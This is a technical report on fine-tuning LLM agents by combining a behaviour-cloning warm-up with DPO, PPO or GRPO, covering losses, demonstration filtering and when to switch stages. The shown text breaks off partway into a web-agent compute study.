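# Combining behaviour-cloning warm-up with DPO or PPO when fine-tuning LLM agents: in sequence, alternating or jointly

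## What is being combined

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several turns. It writes an action, such as a search query or a shell command, reads the resulting observation, and writes its next action with all of the earlier text as input. Developers can train the agent on demonstrations, which are successful attempts by a person, a script or a stronger model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on these demonstrations makes the agent more likely to produce the same actions. Agent researchers usually call this behaviour cloning (BC), an older name from robotics. Developers can also train the agent on its own attempts. They score those attempts and use a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly PPO or GRPO) or a preference algorithm (usually DPO) to make the better ones more likely.

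Most recipes use both imitation and learning from rewards or preferences, usually in that order, with imitation as a warm-up. Some developers instead alternate between the two or add them into a single loss. Much of the evidence comparing these arrangements directly comes from mathematical reasoning, where the model writes one long answer without interacting with an environment. This is easier than a multi-turn task, and the results may not carry over.

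### A shopping task, written out

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon, and crowd workers wrote 12,087 instructions for it. The agent can type a search query on the search page and click buttons everywhere else. The episode ends when it clicks "buy". Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, print one attempt by an agent that had learned only by imitation:

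| Symbol | Content |
|---|---|
| $u$ (instruction) | Find a hair growth treatment, colour option "3pc", for under 40 dollars |
| $a_1$ (action) | search[hair growth treatment 3pc] |
| $o_1$ (observation) | A page of search results |
| $a_2$ | click[B09S12LVLZ], a three-piece ginger cream set at 15.99 dollars |
| $o_2$ | The product page |
| $a_3$ | click[buy now] |
| $r$ (reward) | 0.5 |

Before each action the agent also wrote a few lines of reasoning, and $a_t$ stands for the reasoning and the command together. Before $a_3$ it mistakenly reasoned that the product was already a three-piece set, so there was no option to check. A second agent, further trained on failed attempts, ran the same search, opened the same product, clicked "3pcs" and bought it, for a reward of 1.0.

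WebShop computes the reward from a formula:

$$r = q\cdot\frac{\text{attributes matched}+\text{options matched}+p}{\text{attributes requested}+\text{options requested}+1}$$

The numerator counts the requested attributes and options that the purchase has, and $p$ is 1 if the price is within the buyer's limit and 0 otherwise. The factor $q$ lowers the score if the purchase is the wrong type of product. This is an outcome reward, a single score given at the end. WebShop has no step rewards, which would score each action separately, so a training algorithm receives the 0.5 without any indication that $a_3$ was the mistake.

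Some notation will serve for everything that follows. Write $h_t=(u,a_1,o_1,\dots,a_{t-1},o_{t-1})$ for the history before turn $t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$ for the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, writes action $a_t$ after that history. The function $\pi_\theta$ is the agent's policy. A trajectory $e=(u,a_1,o_1,\dots,a_n)$ is the full record of one attempt with $n$ actions, and its probability is the product of its action probabilities:

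$$\pi_\theta(e\mid u)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Strictly, the probability of $e$ also depends on how likely the environment is to return each observation. In WebShop the action determines the next page, so those factors all equal 1. In other environments they do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient. The product also shrinks as the trajectory gets longer. An agent that gives the right action probability 0.9 at every turn completes a three-action trajectory 73% of the time and a thirty-action one 4% of the time. In mathematical reasoning $n=1$, because the answer is the only "action" and there are no observations.

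### Imitation and its limits

Behaviour cloning minimises the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions. Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BC}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,e)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of expert trajectories and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. In code, the developer joins the whole trajectory into one string of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_L$ and gives each token a mask $m_k$, equal to 1 if the agent wrote the token and 0 if it belongs to the instruction or an observation. The loss for one trajectory is then

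$$-\sum_{k=1}^{L} m_k\log\pi_\theta(x_k\mid x_{<k})$$

where $x_{<k}$ is all the text before token $k$. Without the mask, most of the training signal in WebShop would go into predicting product pages. With it, the pages still shape the agent's choices as input, but the model gets no credit for guessing them. (Readers who go to Song and colleagues' paper will find the trajectory-level loss printed without its logarithm. Their token-level version has it.)

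This loss does not include reward. Successful demonstrations show an expert clicking the colour option, but none show someone skipping it and losing half the score, so the agent has no evidence of how skipping it affects the score. The expert also produced every history in $\mathcal{D}$. Once deployed, the agent must act on histories it produced itself, including ones with errors, for which it has no demonstrations to imitate.

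*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the classic analysis of this problem from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. If a cloned policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states, a task lasts $T$ steps, and the loss at each step is at most 1, the policy's total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. This is because the policy has $T$ chances to make a first mistake, after which it may be in unfamiliar states and lose up to 1 on each of up to $T$ remaining steps. With a 1% error rate, the bound is 0.25 for a five-step task, about the length of a WebShop demonstration, and 64 for an 80-step task, the length needed to fix some software bugs.

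Ross and colleagues also show that it helps to keep the error rate low on the states that the learner itself visits. If $\epsilon$ is that error rate, the excess cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ (in this formula only) is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Where mistakes are easy to repair, $u$ is small and the excess cost grows at most linearly with $T$. Their algorithm, DAgger, achieves this by letting the learner act and asking the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, so an expert must be available throughout training.

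The quadratic bound is a worst case, and LLM training meets some of the conditions for avoiding it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that cloning avoids quadratic growth when it uses the log loss, the policy shares its parameters across time steps, the expert is deterministic, and the class of policies under training contains the expert's. With a single reward between 0 and 1 per attempt, their bound does not grow with the horizon. An LLM agent trains on the log loss and uses the same weights at every turn, so it meets the first two conditions. The other two are doubtful, because demonstrations sampled from a large model come from a random expert, and a model with 7 billion parameters may be unable to represent the policy of a teacher many times its size. For random experts with rewards at every step, Foster and colleagues find that quadratic growth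 is unavoidable in general unless an extra condition holds, similar to mistakes being easy to repair.

Theory leaves the matter open for real agents, so it has to be measured. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied two software-engineering agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had been trained by behaviour cloning on trajectories from an expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran the students and the expert on ten bug-fixing tasks, converted the history at every turn into a vector, and measured the distance between the students' vectors and the expert's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, climbed steeply until turn 30 and kept rising after that, while random subsets of the expert's own attempts stayed close to one another. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a student can take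 a different route from the expert and still fix the bug. Still, the students drifted even after cloning, as the theory would predict.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, found a related pattern in a software agent with 4 billion parameters. They measured the divergence between student and teacher on histories that the student had produced, which reflect the situations it would actually face. Cloning first cut this divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further training on expert trajectories raised it to about 0.126.

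### One objective, three algorithms

Training on the agent's own attempts needs a goal that mentions reward. The standard one is expected reward minus a penalty for straying from a starting point:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{u,\;e\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid u)}\big[r(u,e)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid u)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid u)\big]$$

The first term averages the reward over tasks $u$ and over rollouts, which are trajectories sampled from the model being trained. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the agent, usually taken at the end of the warm-up. The KL divergence is the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid u)}$ over rollouts. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta>0$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised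 Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most training after pre-training fits this template, with supervised fine-tuning as a special case that has an unusual reward.

When the environment is deterministic, the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(e\mid u)=\frac{1}{Z(u)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid u)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(u,e)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(u)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The ideal agent is the reference model with its good trajectories scaled up. How far up depends on $\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the value Song and colleagues used for WebShop, a trajectory that scores 1.0 gains a factor of $e^5\approx148$ over one that scores 0.5. At $\beta=0.5$, their value for a household simulator, the same gap is worth a factor of only 2.7. A trajectory to which the reference model gives zero probability keeps zero probability whatever its reward. The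 warm-up therefore matters twice, as the place where the second stage starts and as the anchor that holds it.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, approaches the objective in small steps. The current agent, call it $\pi_{\text{old}}$, produces a batch of rollouts, and the algorithm then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k m_k\min\big(\rho_kA_k,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_k,1-c,1+c)\,A_k\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_k=\frac{\pi_\theta(x_k\mid x_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_k\mid x_{<k})}$$

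The ratio $\rho_k$ measures how much the update has changed the probability of token $k$, and the mask $m_k$ again limits training to the agent's own tokens. The advantage $A_k$ estimates how much better the attempt went than predicted just before that token. PPO usually trains a second network, the value model $V$, to make this prediction, and in the simplest version $A_k=r(u,e)-V(x_{<k})$. The function $\mathrm{clip}$ keeps the ratio between $1-c$ and $1+c$. With $c=0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than 20% does not improve the objective any further, which limits how far one lucky batch can move the policy. The KL penalty is either subtracted from the reward or added to the loss as an extra term.

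GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) keeps the clipped update and drops the value model. Zhihong Shao and colleagues published it in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, and developers have since carried it over to agents. The current agent makes $G$ attempts at the same task, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and every token of attempt $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

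where $\mathrm{std}$ is the standard deviation. Suppose four attempts at the hair treatment task score 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Their advantages are $+1.41$, 0, 0 and $-1.41$, so the update raises the probability of the whole first trajectory and lowers that of the whole last one. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group supplies no reward signal. An agent that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way, which is one of the main practical arguments for a warm-up.

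DPO (direct preference optimisation), from Rafael Rafailov and colleagues in 2023, uses the exact solution instead of climbing towards it. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward through the policy:

$$r(u,e)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(e\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid u)}+\beta\log Z(u)$$

Now take a preference pair, a better trajectory $e_w$ and a worse one $e_l$ for the same task. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, sets the probability that $e_w$ beats $e_l$ to $\sigma\big(r(u,e_w)-r(u,e_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The awkward $Z(u)$ is the same for both trajectories and cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the observed preferences gives the loss

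$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,e_w,e_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_w\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_w\mid u)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e_l\mid u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e_l\mid u)}\Big)\Big]$$

The two WebShop attempts above would make such a pair, with the 1.0 purchase as $e_w$ and the 0.5 purchase as $e_l$. The DPO update needs only stored pairs, without a reward model, a value model or a running environment. However, the derivation relies on the exact solution, which no policy can in general reach when the environment responds at random, because the agent controls its actions but not the environment's responses.

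All of these methods update the agent with a weighted sum of gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$. In Li and colleagues' comparison, cloning takes histories and actions from the expert and weights every action equally, while policy-gradient methods (the family of PPO and GRPO) take both from the agent and weight each action by its advantage, which can be negative. Their comparison does not cover DPO, but differentiating its loss shows that it puts a positive weight on every action in $e_w$ and a negative weight of equal size on every action in $e_l$. Both weights shrink as the agent learns to tell $e_w$ from $e_l$. Because all the methods share this weighted-gradient form, they can be mixed, even in one gradient step.

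### Sequential, alternating and joint

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents*, divide the combinations in two. In a sequential method, supervised training on good trajectories comes first and reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, comes second. Non-sequential methods alternate between the two phases or adjust the balance as training goes on. They classify eight methods:

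| Method | Imitation | Second algorithm | What supplies the reward or preference | Survey's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | BC | DPO | Environment reward | Sequential |
| AGILE | BC | PPO | Task success, less the cost of asking an expert | Sequential |
| AMOR | SFT | KTO | Expert and human feedback | Sequential |
| STeCa | SFT | Policy gradient | Custom and model-based rewards | Sequential |
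| SaySelf | SFT | PPO | Custom reward for well-calibrated confidence | Sequential |
| RL4VLM | SFT | PPO | Environment reward, for a vision-language model | Sequential |
| OPTIMA | SFT | DPO | Task metrics and human preferences, for several agents | Non-sequential |
| IPR | SFT | DPO | Expert and environment, per step and per trajectory | Non-sequential |

(KTO, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, is a relative of DPO that learns from single outputs marked good or bad instead of from pairs.)

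The division between sequential and non-sequential methods is useful but imprecise. ETO, the method in Song and colleagues' paper, counts as sequential even though it is iterative. After one stage of behaviour cloning, it repeats a cycle in which the agent explores, developers pair its failures with expert successes, and DPO trains the agent on those pairs. IPR, from Xiong and colleagues, also begins with a complete supervised stage, but it counts as non-sequential because imitation continues in every later round. Each round adds a supervised loss on the successful trajectory to two DPO losses, one on whole trajectories and one on single steps. Du and colleagues leave out this supervised loss when they describe IPR as supervised training followed by repeated rounds of both kinds of DPO, and on that description it would belong with ETO.

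*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also sorts methods by where the trajectories come from, calling training on outside material off-policy and training on the model's own fresh rollouts on-policy. This distinction describes the problem with cloning very well but is less useful for questions of order. ETO belongs partly to each category, since each of its pairs compares an expert's trajectory with one of the agent's own.

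This report classifies combinations of imitation with DPO or PPO by what happens to the supervised loss once preference or reinforcement learning has begun. A combination is *sequential* if the supervised loss stops before the second stage begins. The checkpoint at which it stops is the switch point, and the second stage may repeat any number of times. A combination is *alternating* if training switches repeatedly between supervised updates and preference or reinforcement updates. It is *joint* if both signals enter one loss or one training step. Alternating and joint schemes may also start with a warm-up, so the presence of a warm-up does not determine the type. By these definitions, ETO is sequential with a repeated second stage, OPTIMA is alternating because it switches between SFT and DPO, and IPR is joint after a warm-up.

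## Preparing expert trajectories and running the warm-up

*Fisher-R1* (2026) describes a typical warm-up, used to train an agent that tests statistical hypotheses by running code. The teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced 4,611 trajectories on a sample of synthetic tasks. The developers kept the 3,851 (83.5%) that had a valid format and reached the correct decision, with any reported p-value on the correct side of 0.05 and within a factor of ten of the answer key. They removed leaked answers from the text and wrote each trajectory in the tagged format the agent would later use in reinforcement learning. Then they trained the model on only the teacher's turns, with the code outputs as context. Other teams follow a similar process but differ in who provides the demonstrations and how much they discard.

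### Choosing a demonstrator

People can demonstrate tasks that no model yet solves, but they are slow, and a log of their clicks lacks the written reasoning that an agent produces before each action. A script can generate trajectories with little effort if its programmer can read the simulator's hidden state, but these also lack reasoning and follow only the routes the programmer foresaw. A stronger model supplies both reasoning and actions, for as many trajectories as the budget allows. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes using a stronger model as the dominant pattern.

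Trajectories reconstructed from expert records may train an agent less well than those from a teacher working in the environment. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to diagnose patients in a simulator built from 2,896 published case reports. The agent starts with the patient's history and physical examination, then orders tests over at most eight turns. For one training set, a language model rewrote each case report as a sequence of tests and findings. In these "gold" trajectories, every test is informative and leads directly towards the right diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them alone did no better than the prompted base model. It had learned the layout of a differential diagnosis but got stuck when a test was unavailable or inconclusive. Hsu and colleagues concluded that the demonstrations must come from teachers who face those obstacles in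 the simulator.

Developers often give the teacher help that the student will not have, and they have to remove it before training. *Terminal-World* (2026), which trains command-line agents, gave its teacher a written guideline for each task to keep it on task. Leaving the guidelines in the training prompts made the student substantially worse. The teacher's reasoning can also reveal the help it was given. In *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (2026), the teacher saw the correct tools while breaking down a request, so the developers discarded its reasoning from that step. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes removing only part of the teacher's instructions, so that the model learns to follow good practice without being told to.

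### Sampling several attempts

Teachers usually sample with some randomness. *HybridResearcher* (2026) used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. The resulting trajectories may still be variations on one strategy. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that their teacher, Qwen3-32B, made only 1.40 tool calls per research question on average and hardly ever opened a web page. They therefore added random plans of three to eight tool calls to its prompt. It then made 2.05 calls on average and followed the plan in 28% of trajectories. When they also began each of its thoughts with a hint about the next tool, these figures rose to 4.36 calls and 77%.

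Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per question, kept those with a valid format and a correct answer, and had Claude paraphrase the planted hints. They then repeated the whole process without the hints. After reinforcement learning, the scores without hints were lower on multi-hop questions (0.609 against 0.650) and on the web-browsing benchmark WebWalkerQA (0.411 against 0.474), but higher on GPQA, a set of hard science questions (0.511 against 0.475).

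Several demonstrations per task can teach the student that more than one route works. Hsu and colleagues trained on 32,681 examples, about eleven per case. They found that mixing two teachers helped most after filtering and that restarting attempts from an intermediate turn helped consistently. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that more solutions per problem improve performance on unfamiliar problems, but this result concerns reasoning tasks, not multi-turn agents.

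Better demonstrations can make up for having far fewer of them. *Terminal-World* trained on 5,723 trajectories. Nemotron-Terminal, the model family from *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), trained on 490,500 samples, of which 226,300 were auxiliary data on mathematics, code and software engineering. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the 32-billion-parameter model from *Terminal-World* solved 31.5% and the Nemotron-Terminal model of the same size solved 27.0%. Training on only part of the *Terminal-World* data gave clearly worse results, so quantity still mattered.

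### Keeping successes, and perhaps some failures

Most developers keep only successful trajectories. *Dockerless* (2026) provides evidence for some kind of selection. A coding agent trained on 16,000 unfiltered trajectories did no better than its base model on any of three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it scored 58.8. An agent trained on the 4,000 trajectories that a verifier model ranked highest scored 60.6, and one trained on a random 4,000 scored 58.2.

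The case for discarding every failure is weaker. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), removing failed attempts barely changed the score on one set of tasks (56.4 against 56.0). With a harder set, it raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4 using half the data, but each score has a spread of two to three points. In *Terminal-World*, dropping failures hurt performance more than shrinking the dataset did, which the paper attributes to the failures covering harder tasks and containing more recovery from errors. Training the model to avoid the failed trajectories lowered performance further, plausibly because a failed attempt can contain many sensible actions. However, the *Terminal-World* teacher had guidelines to follow, so its failures may have been unusually instructive.

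*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that keeping only successes can remove the failed installations and dead ends from which an agent would learn to recover. A length limit may have the same effect by accident. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) kept 38,382 of 155,144 passing coding runs, mainly because of a cap of 32,768 tokens, and the long runs it removed may well have included useful recoveries. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) uses a language model judge to select for recovery directly. The judge rejects agents that repeat a failing command or assume success without checking, and looks for ones that understand an error and change their approach. This seems a sensible response to the weakness of cloning, because the student sees histories that contain mistakes together with a good next action.

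### Whole trajectories or single turns

Developers commonly write a trajectory as a dialogue. In *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), for example, the instruction and observations are user messages, and the reasoning and tool calls are assistant messages for the model to learn. Training on whole trajectories runs the entire dialogue through the model once and masks the user messages in the loss. Turn-level training makes $n$ examples from $n$ actions, each with the history $h_t$ as the input and the action $a_t$ as the target. Both raise the same probabilities $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$, but averaging the loss within each turn gives a turn with a short click the same weight as one with a page of reasoning. Turn-level training uses more compute because it repeats the earlier text in every example, but it makes bad turns easy to remove.

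Masking can also exclude the bad turns in a trajectory from the loss. *Iris* (2026), which trains a search agent, first rejects trajectories that are wrong, too short or repetitive. It detects repetition by compressing the text, since repetitive text shrinks far more than normal prose. A judge then marks up to 10% of the remaining turns, such as redundant searches. These turns stay in the history with zero loss, so the student learns how the teacher continued after a poor action without learning the action itself.

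Hsu and colleagues filter steps with two measures. Disease Trajectory Consistency (DTC) is the number of links, in a graph of medical knowledge, between the agent's leading diagnosis and the true one. They find the last turn at which this distance is no greater than at the start and cut everything after it. If no turn after the first qualifies, they discard the trajectory. An attempt that ends in the wrong diagnosis can thus still contribute a good opening. Reasoning–Action Consistency (RAC) checks whether the latest tests explain a change of mind:

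$$\mathrm{RAC}_t=\frac{1}{|\Delta_t|}\sum_{d\in\Delta_t}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{T}_{t-1}}\mathrm{dist}(d,a)$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the set of diagnoses that the agent added or dropped at turn $t$, $\mathcal{T}_{t-1}$ is the set of tests it ordered one turn earlier, and $\mathrm{dist}$ counts links in a second graph. If the average exceeds 3, they remove the turn that ordered those tests. A looser threshold of 4 kept 78% of the data instead of 53%, but lowered final performance by 3.5%.

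They then tested the effects of the format and the filter separately on two sizes of Qwen3.5. The table gives diagnostic accuracy on MedR-Bench, a multi-turn benchmark, after the warm-up (SFT) and again after GRPO (RL). The base models scored 0.44 (9B) and 0.46 (27B).

| Filter | Format | 9B, SFT | 9B, SFT then RL | 27B, SFT | 27B, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis only | Whole trajectories | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
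| Correct diagnosis only | Single turns | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| DTC and RAC | Single turns | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Switching to single turns made almost no difference by itself. With single turns throughout, the step-level filter added 0.06 to the 9B model's score after the warm-up and 0.05 after reinforcement learning. It added only 0.02 to the 27B model's score at both points, and the final 27B score had a standard deviation of 0.024 between runs, so the benefit is convincing only for the smaller model. Hsu and colleagues say turn-level training made the step-level filter possible, but they did not try the filter with whole trajectories, and the masks in *Iris* suggest that it could work there too.

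### A warm-up for three policies

Turn-level examples also let developers replace the history with something shorter. Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, trained one set of weights to play three roles. They started from existing expert trajectories and used the language model DeepSeek to divide them into subtasks and write progress notes. This produced three sets of demonstrations:

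| Role | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| High-level policy | Instruction, completed subtasks, last progress note, current observation | Next subtask |
| Low-level policy | Current subtask, progress note, current observation | Next action |
| Local progress policy | Current subtask, last action, new observation, previous note | Updated note |

The warm-up applies the ordinary cloning loss to all three sets for five epochs. The input stays about the same length however long the task runs, but at test time the agent depends on its own notes, so errors can accumulate through them too. Zhen and colleagues report that cloning alone beat earlier methods, including Song and colleagues' ETO. Some of that advantage may come from DeepSeek's annotations, which ETO did not have. The second stage was offline reinforcement learning on stored trajectories, so the result does not show how well this warm-up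 would prepare an agent for PPO or DPO. Zhen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs high-quality demonstrations and that subtasks are hard to define in messier environments.

### How much reasoning to imitate

Long reasoning traces may contain useful planning and self-correction, but they take more compute to generate and train on, and the student may also copy their padding. *T2PO* (Wang, Cui et al., 2026) tested a warm-up with short traces on WebShop. The student imitated concise reasoning from GPT-4. This was meant to teach it valid formatting and a sensible range of actions, leaving more elaborate search to reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the student bought a fully correct product in 71.3% of episodes. The paper's main method, which cuts off reasoning once the model's uncertainty stops changing and resamples unproductive turns, reached 81.6%.

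Wang and colleagues explain that short demonstrations stabilised early training, but the reasoning gradually became long and repetitive again because nothing in the second stage controlled it. No comparison run imitated long traces from the same teacher, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of trace length. Zeng and colleagues used Claude to shorten and paraphrase the teacher's thoughts, but leaving out this step lowered the multi-hop score only from 0.650 to 0.648. They infer that concise wording matters less than whether the reasoning leads to the right tool calls. A rigid template can do harm, though. Hsu and colleagues improved their agent by writing 10% of the trajectories as free-form reasoning.

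### Training and checkpoints

The training run is short. *Iris* and *Terminal-World* used two epochs (passes through the data), Zeng and colleagues 2.5, Hsu and colleagues three, and Zhen and colleagues five. Learning rates vary more, from $5\times10^{-6}$ in Zeng and colleagues' work to $2\times10^{-4}$ in Hsu and colleagues', and do not transfer directly between setups. For instance, Zhen and colleagues used $10^{-4}$ with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights and usually allows higher learning rates.

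It makes sense to save several checkpoints per epoch and run each in the environment on held-out tasks, with several attempts per task. The training loss is computed only on the teacher's histories, so it is not enough to determine which checkpoint is best for switching to DPO or PPO.

### Without an expert

If no demonstrator is available, the model can generate its own training trajectories. In rejection fine-tuning, the base model attempts the training tasks, the developer keeps trajectories that score above a threshold, and supervised training makes the actions in them more likely. In the weighted-gradient form, actions have weight 1 if their trajectory was kept and 0 if it was rejected. Training on the model's own histories reduces the mismatch that affects cloning, but the model learns nothing directly from its failures.

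Wang and colleagues mainly warmed up their Qwen3 models by training them on the models' own high-scoring trajectories, usually for one epoch and never for more than five. Leaving this stage out cut the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on WebShop after reinforcement learning from 81.6% to 61.3%. Supervised training therefore helped even without an expert, apparently by making the agent's actions valid and narrowing the range it had to explore.

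The method works poorly when successes are rare. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p=0.022$, Qwen3-8B's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the *Terminal-World* evaluation, 16 attempts would give a 30% chance of finding a demonstration. In practice the yield is probably lower, because successes cluster on the easiest tasks. By the formula, three attempts should have solved about 6.5% of the tasks, but they solved only 3.4%, though the difference is only a few tasks. More sampling therefore mostly adds examples of what the model can already do, and harder tasks still need a teacher or a hint.

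Rejection fine-tuning is also a weak replacement for the second stage. Zeng and colleagues gave two 8-billion-parameter search agents the same synthetic warm-up, then continued training one with repeated rejection fine-tuning and the other with GRPO. Over seven benchmarks, the agent trained with rejection fine-tuning averaged 0.464 and the one trained with GRPO averaged 0.580.

### Signs of a bad warm-up

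Invalid actions are the easiest fault to detect. Wang and colleagues check that each output has exactly one reasoning section and one action section, and found that untreated models often omitted tags, duplicated them or mixed prose into the command. A high rate of these errors after the warm-up suggests that the model was trained too little or that the demonstrations and the environment use different formats.

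Copied phrasing is harder to notice because the output looks competent. An agent may repeat the hints planted in its teacher's thoughts, or refer to a guideline that is no longer in the prompt. Hsu and colleagues' gold-only agent similarly reproduced the structure of a diagnosis but didn't adapt when the tests went badly. Searching the outputs for stock phrases from the demonstrations will catch some of this, as will testing the agent on tasks in which a tool fails.

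An agent whose choices vary little can look successful early in reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues compared their warm-up with a plain one that lacked the planned exploration. The agent given the plain warm-up earned higher rewards at first, but it made fewer tool calls and had lower entropy (less varied choices), and its rewards then levelled off and fell behind. Since GRPO needs attempts with different rewards, a useful check is to count how many held-out tasks produce both successes and failures.

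Finally, the training loss can fall while the agent gets worse. Wang and colleagues found that extra epochs of rejection fine-tuning kept lowering the loss but began to damage the model's reasoning and hindered the reinforcement learning that followed. An agent can also have a high average score but a low success rate. Their supervised 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 70.9 out of 100 on WebShop, including partial credit, but bought a fully correct product only 26.6% of the time. After PPO, an agent of the same size averaged 70.3 but succeeded 61.9% of the time.

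## Deciding whether to warm up and when to stop

A warm-up costs demonstrations and can narrow what the agent tries, so developers need a reason to run one. For GRPO, the main reason is that a weak agent produces very few groups of attempts with any information in them. Suppose the agent makes $G$ attempts at a task, each succeeds independently with probability $p$, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The probability that the group is mixed, with at least one success and one failure, is

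$$P_{\text{mixed}}=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

Only mixed groups contribute a gradient, apart from any KL penalty. With eight attempts per task, the formula gives:

| Success rate $p$ | Mixed groups | Rollouts per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,004 |
| 1% | 8% | 104 |
| 5% | 34% | 24 |
| 30% | 94% | 8.5 |
| 50% | 99% | 8.1 |
| 95% | 34% | 24 |
| 99% | 8% | 104 |

If a warm-up raises the success rate $p$ from 1% to 30%, reinforcement learning needs about one-twelfth as many rollouts to get each mixed group. A task the agent almost always solves provides as little training signal as one it almost never solves.

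The rate $p$ is measured for a single task. An agent that averages 30% on a benchmark may solve every task 30% of the time, or it may always solve 30% of the tasks and never solve the rest. In the second case, no group contains both successes and failures. Partial credit, as in WebShop, makes rewards within a group more likely to differ. PPO does not use groups, but it also needs some successes. If every attempt fails, its value model soon predicts failure everywhere and the advantages shrink towards zero.

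Theory gives a similar answer. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, cite a lower bound by Dylan Foster, Zakaria Mhammedi and Dhruv Rohatgi for expected reward with a KL penalty. In the worst case, the number of samples it takes to find a near-optimal policy grows at least in proportion to the smaller of two quantities. One is $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The other is the coverage coefficient, the largest value of $\pi^*(e\mid u)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(e\mid u)$. For one task with a reward of 0 or 1, the exact solution to the objective makes this coefficient

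$$C=\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}\approx\frac{1}{p}\quad\text{for small }\beta$$

With $\beta=0.1$, it is about 100 when the reference model succeeds 1% of the time and 3.3 when it succeeds 30% of the time.

### A compute study on web agents

*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) is an unusually thorough test of when to switch from behaviour cloning to reinforcement learning. The researchers generated demonstrations with Llama 3.3 70B and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the successful ones. They saved checkpoints of the student at regular intervals and started a separate GRPO run from each. They then compared the runs by total compute, including the compute the teacher used on failed demonstrations.

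The experiments used two multi-turn benchmarks. MiniWoB++ has small single-page tasks, such as picking a date, that take two to five steps. WorkArena has 33 enterprise software tasks, such as ordering a laptop or filtering a list, that take three to ten steps. On each benchmark, the experiments measured success on new versions of the training tasks ("held-out goals") and on tasks absent from training ("held-out tasks").

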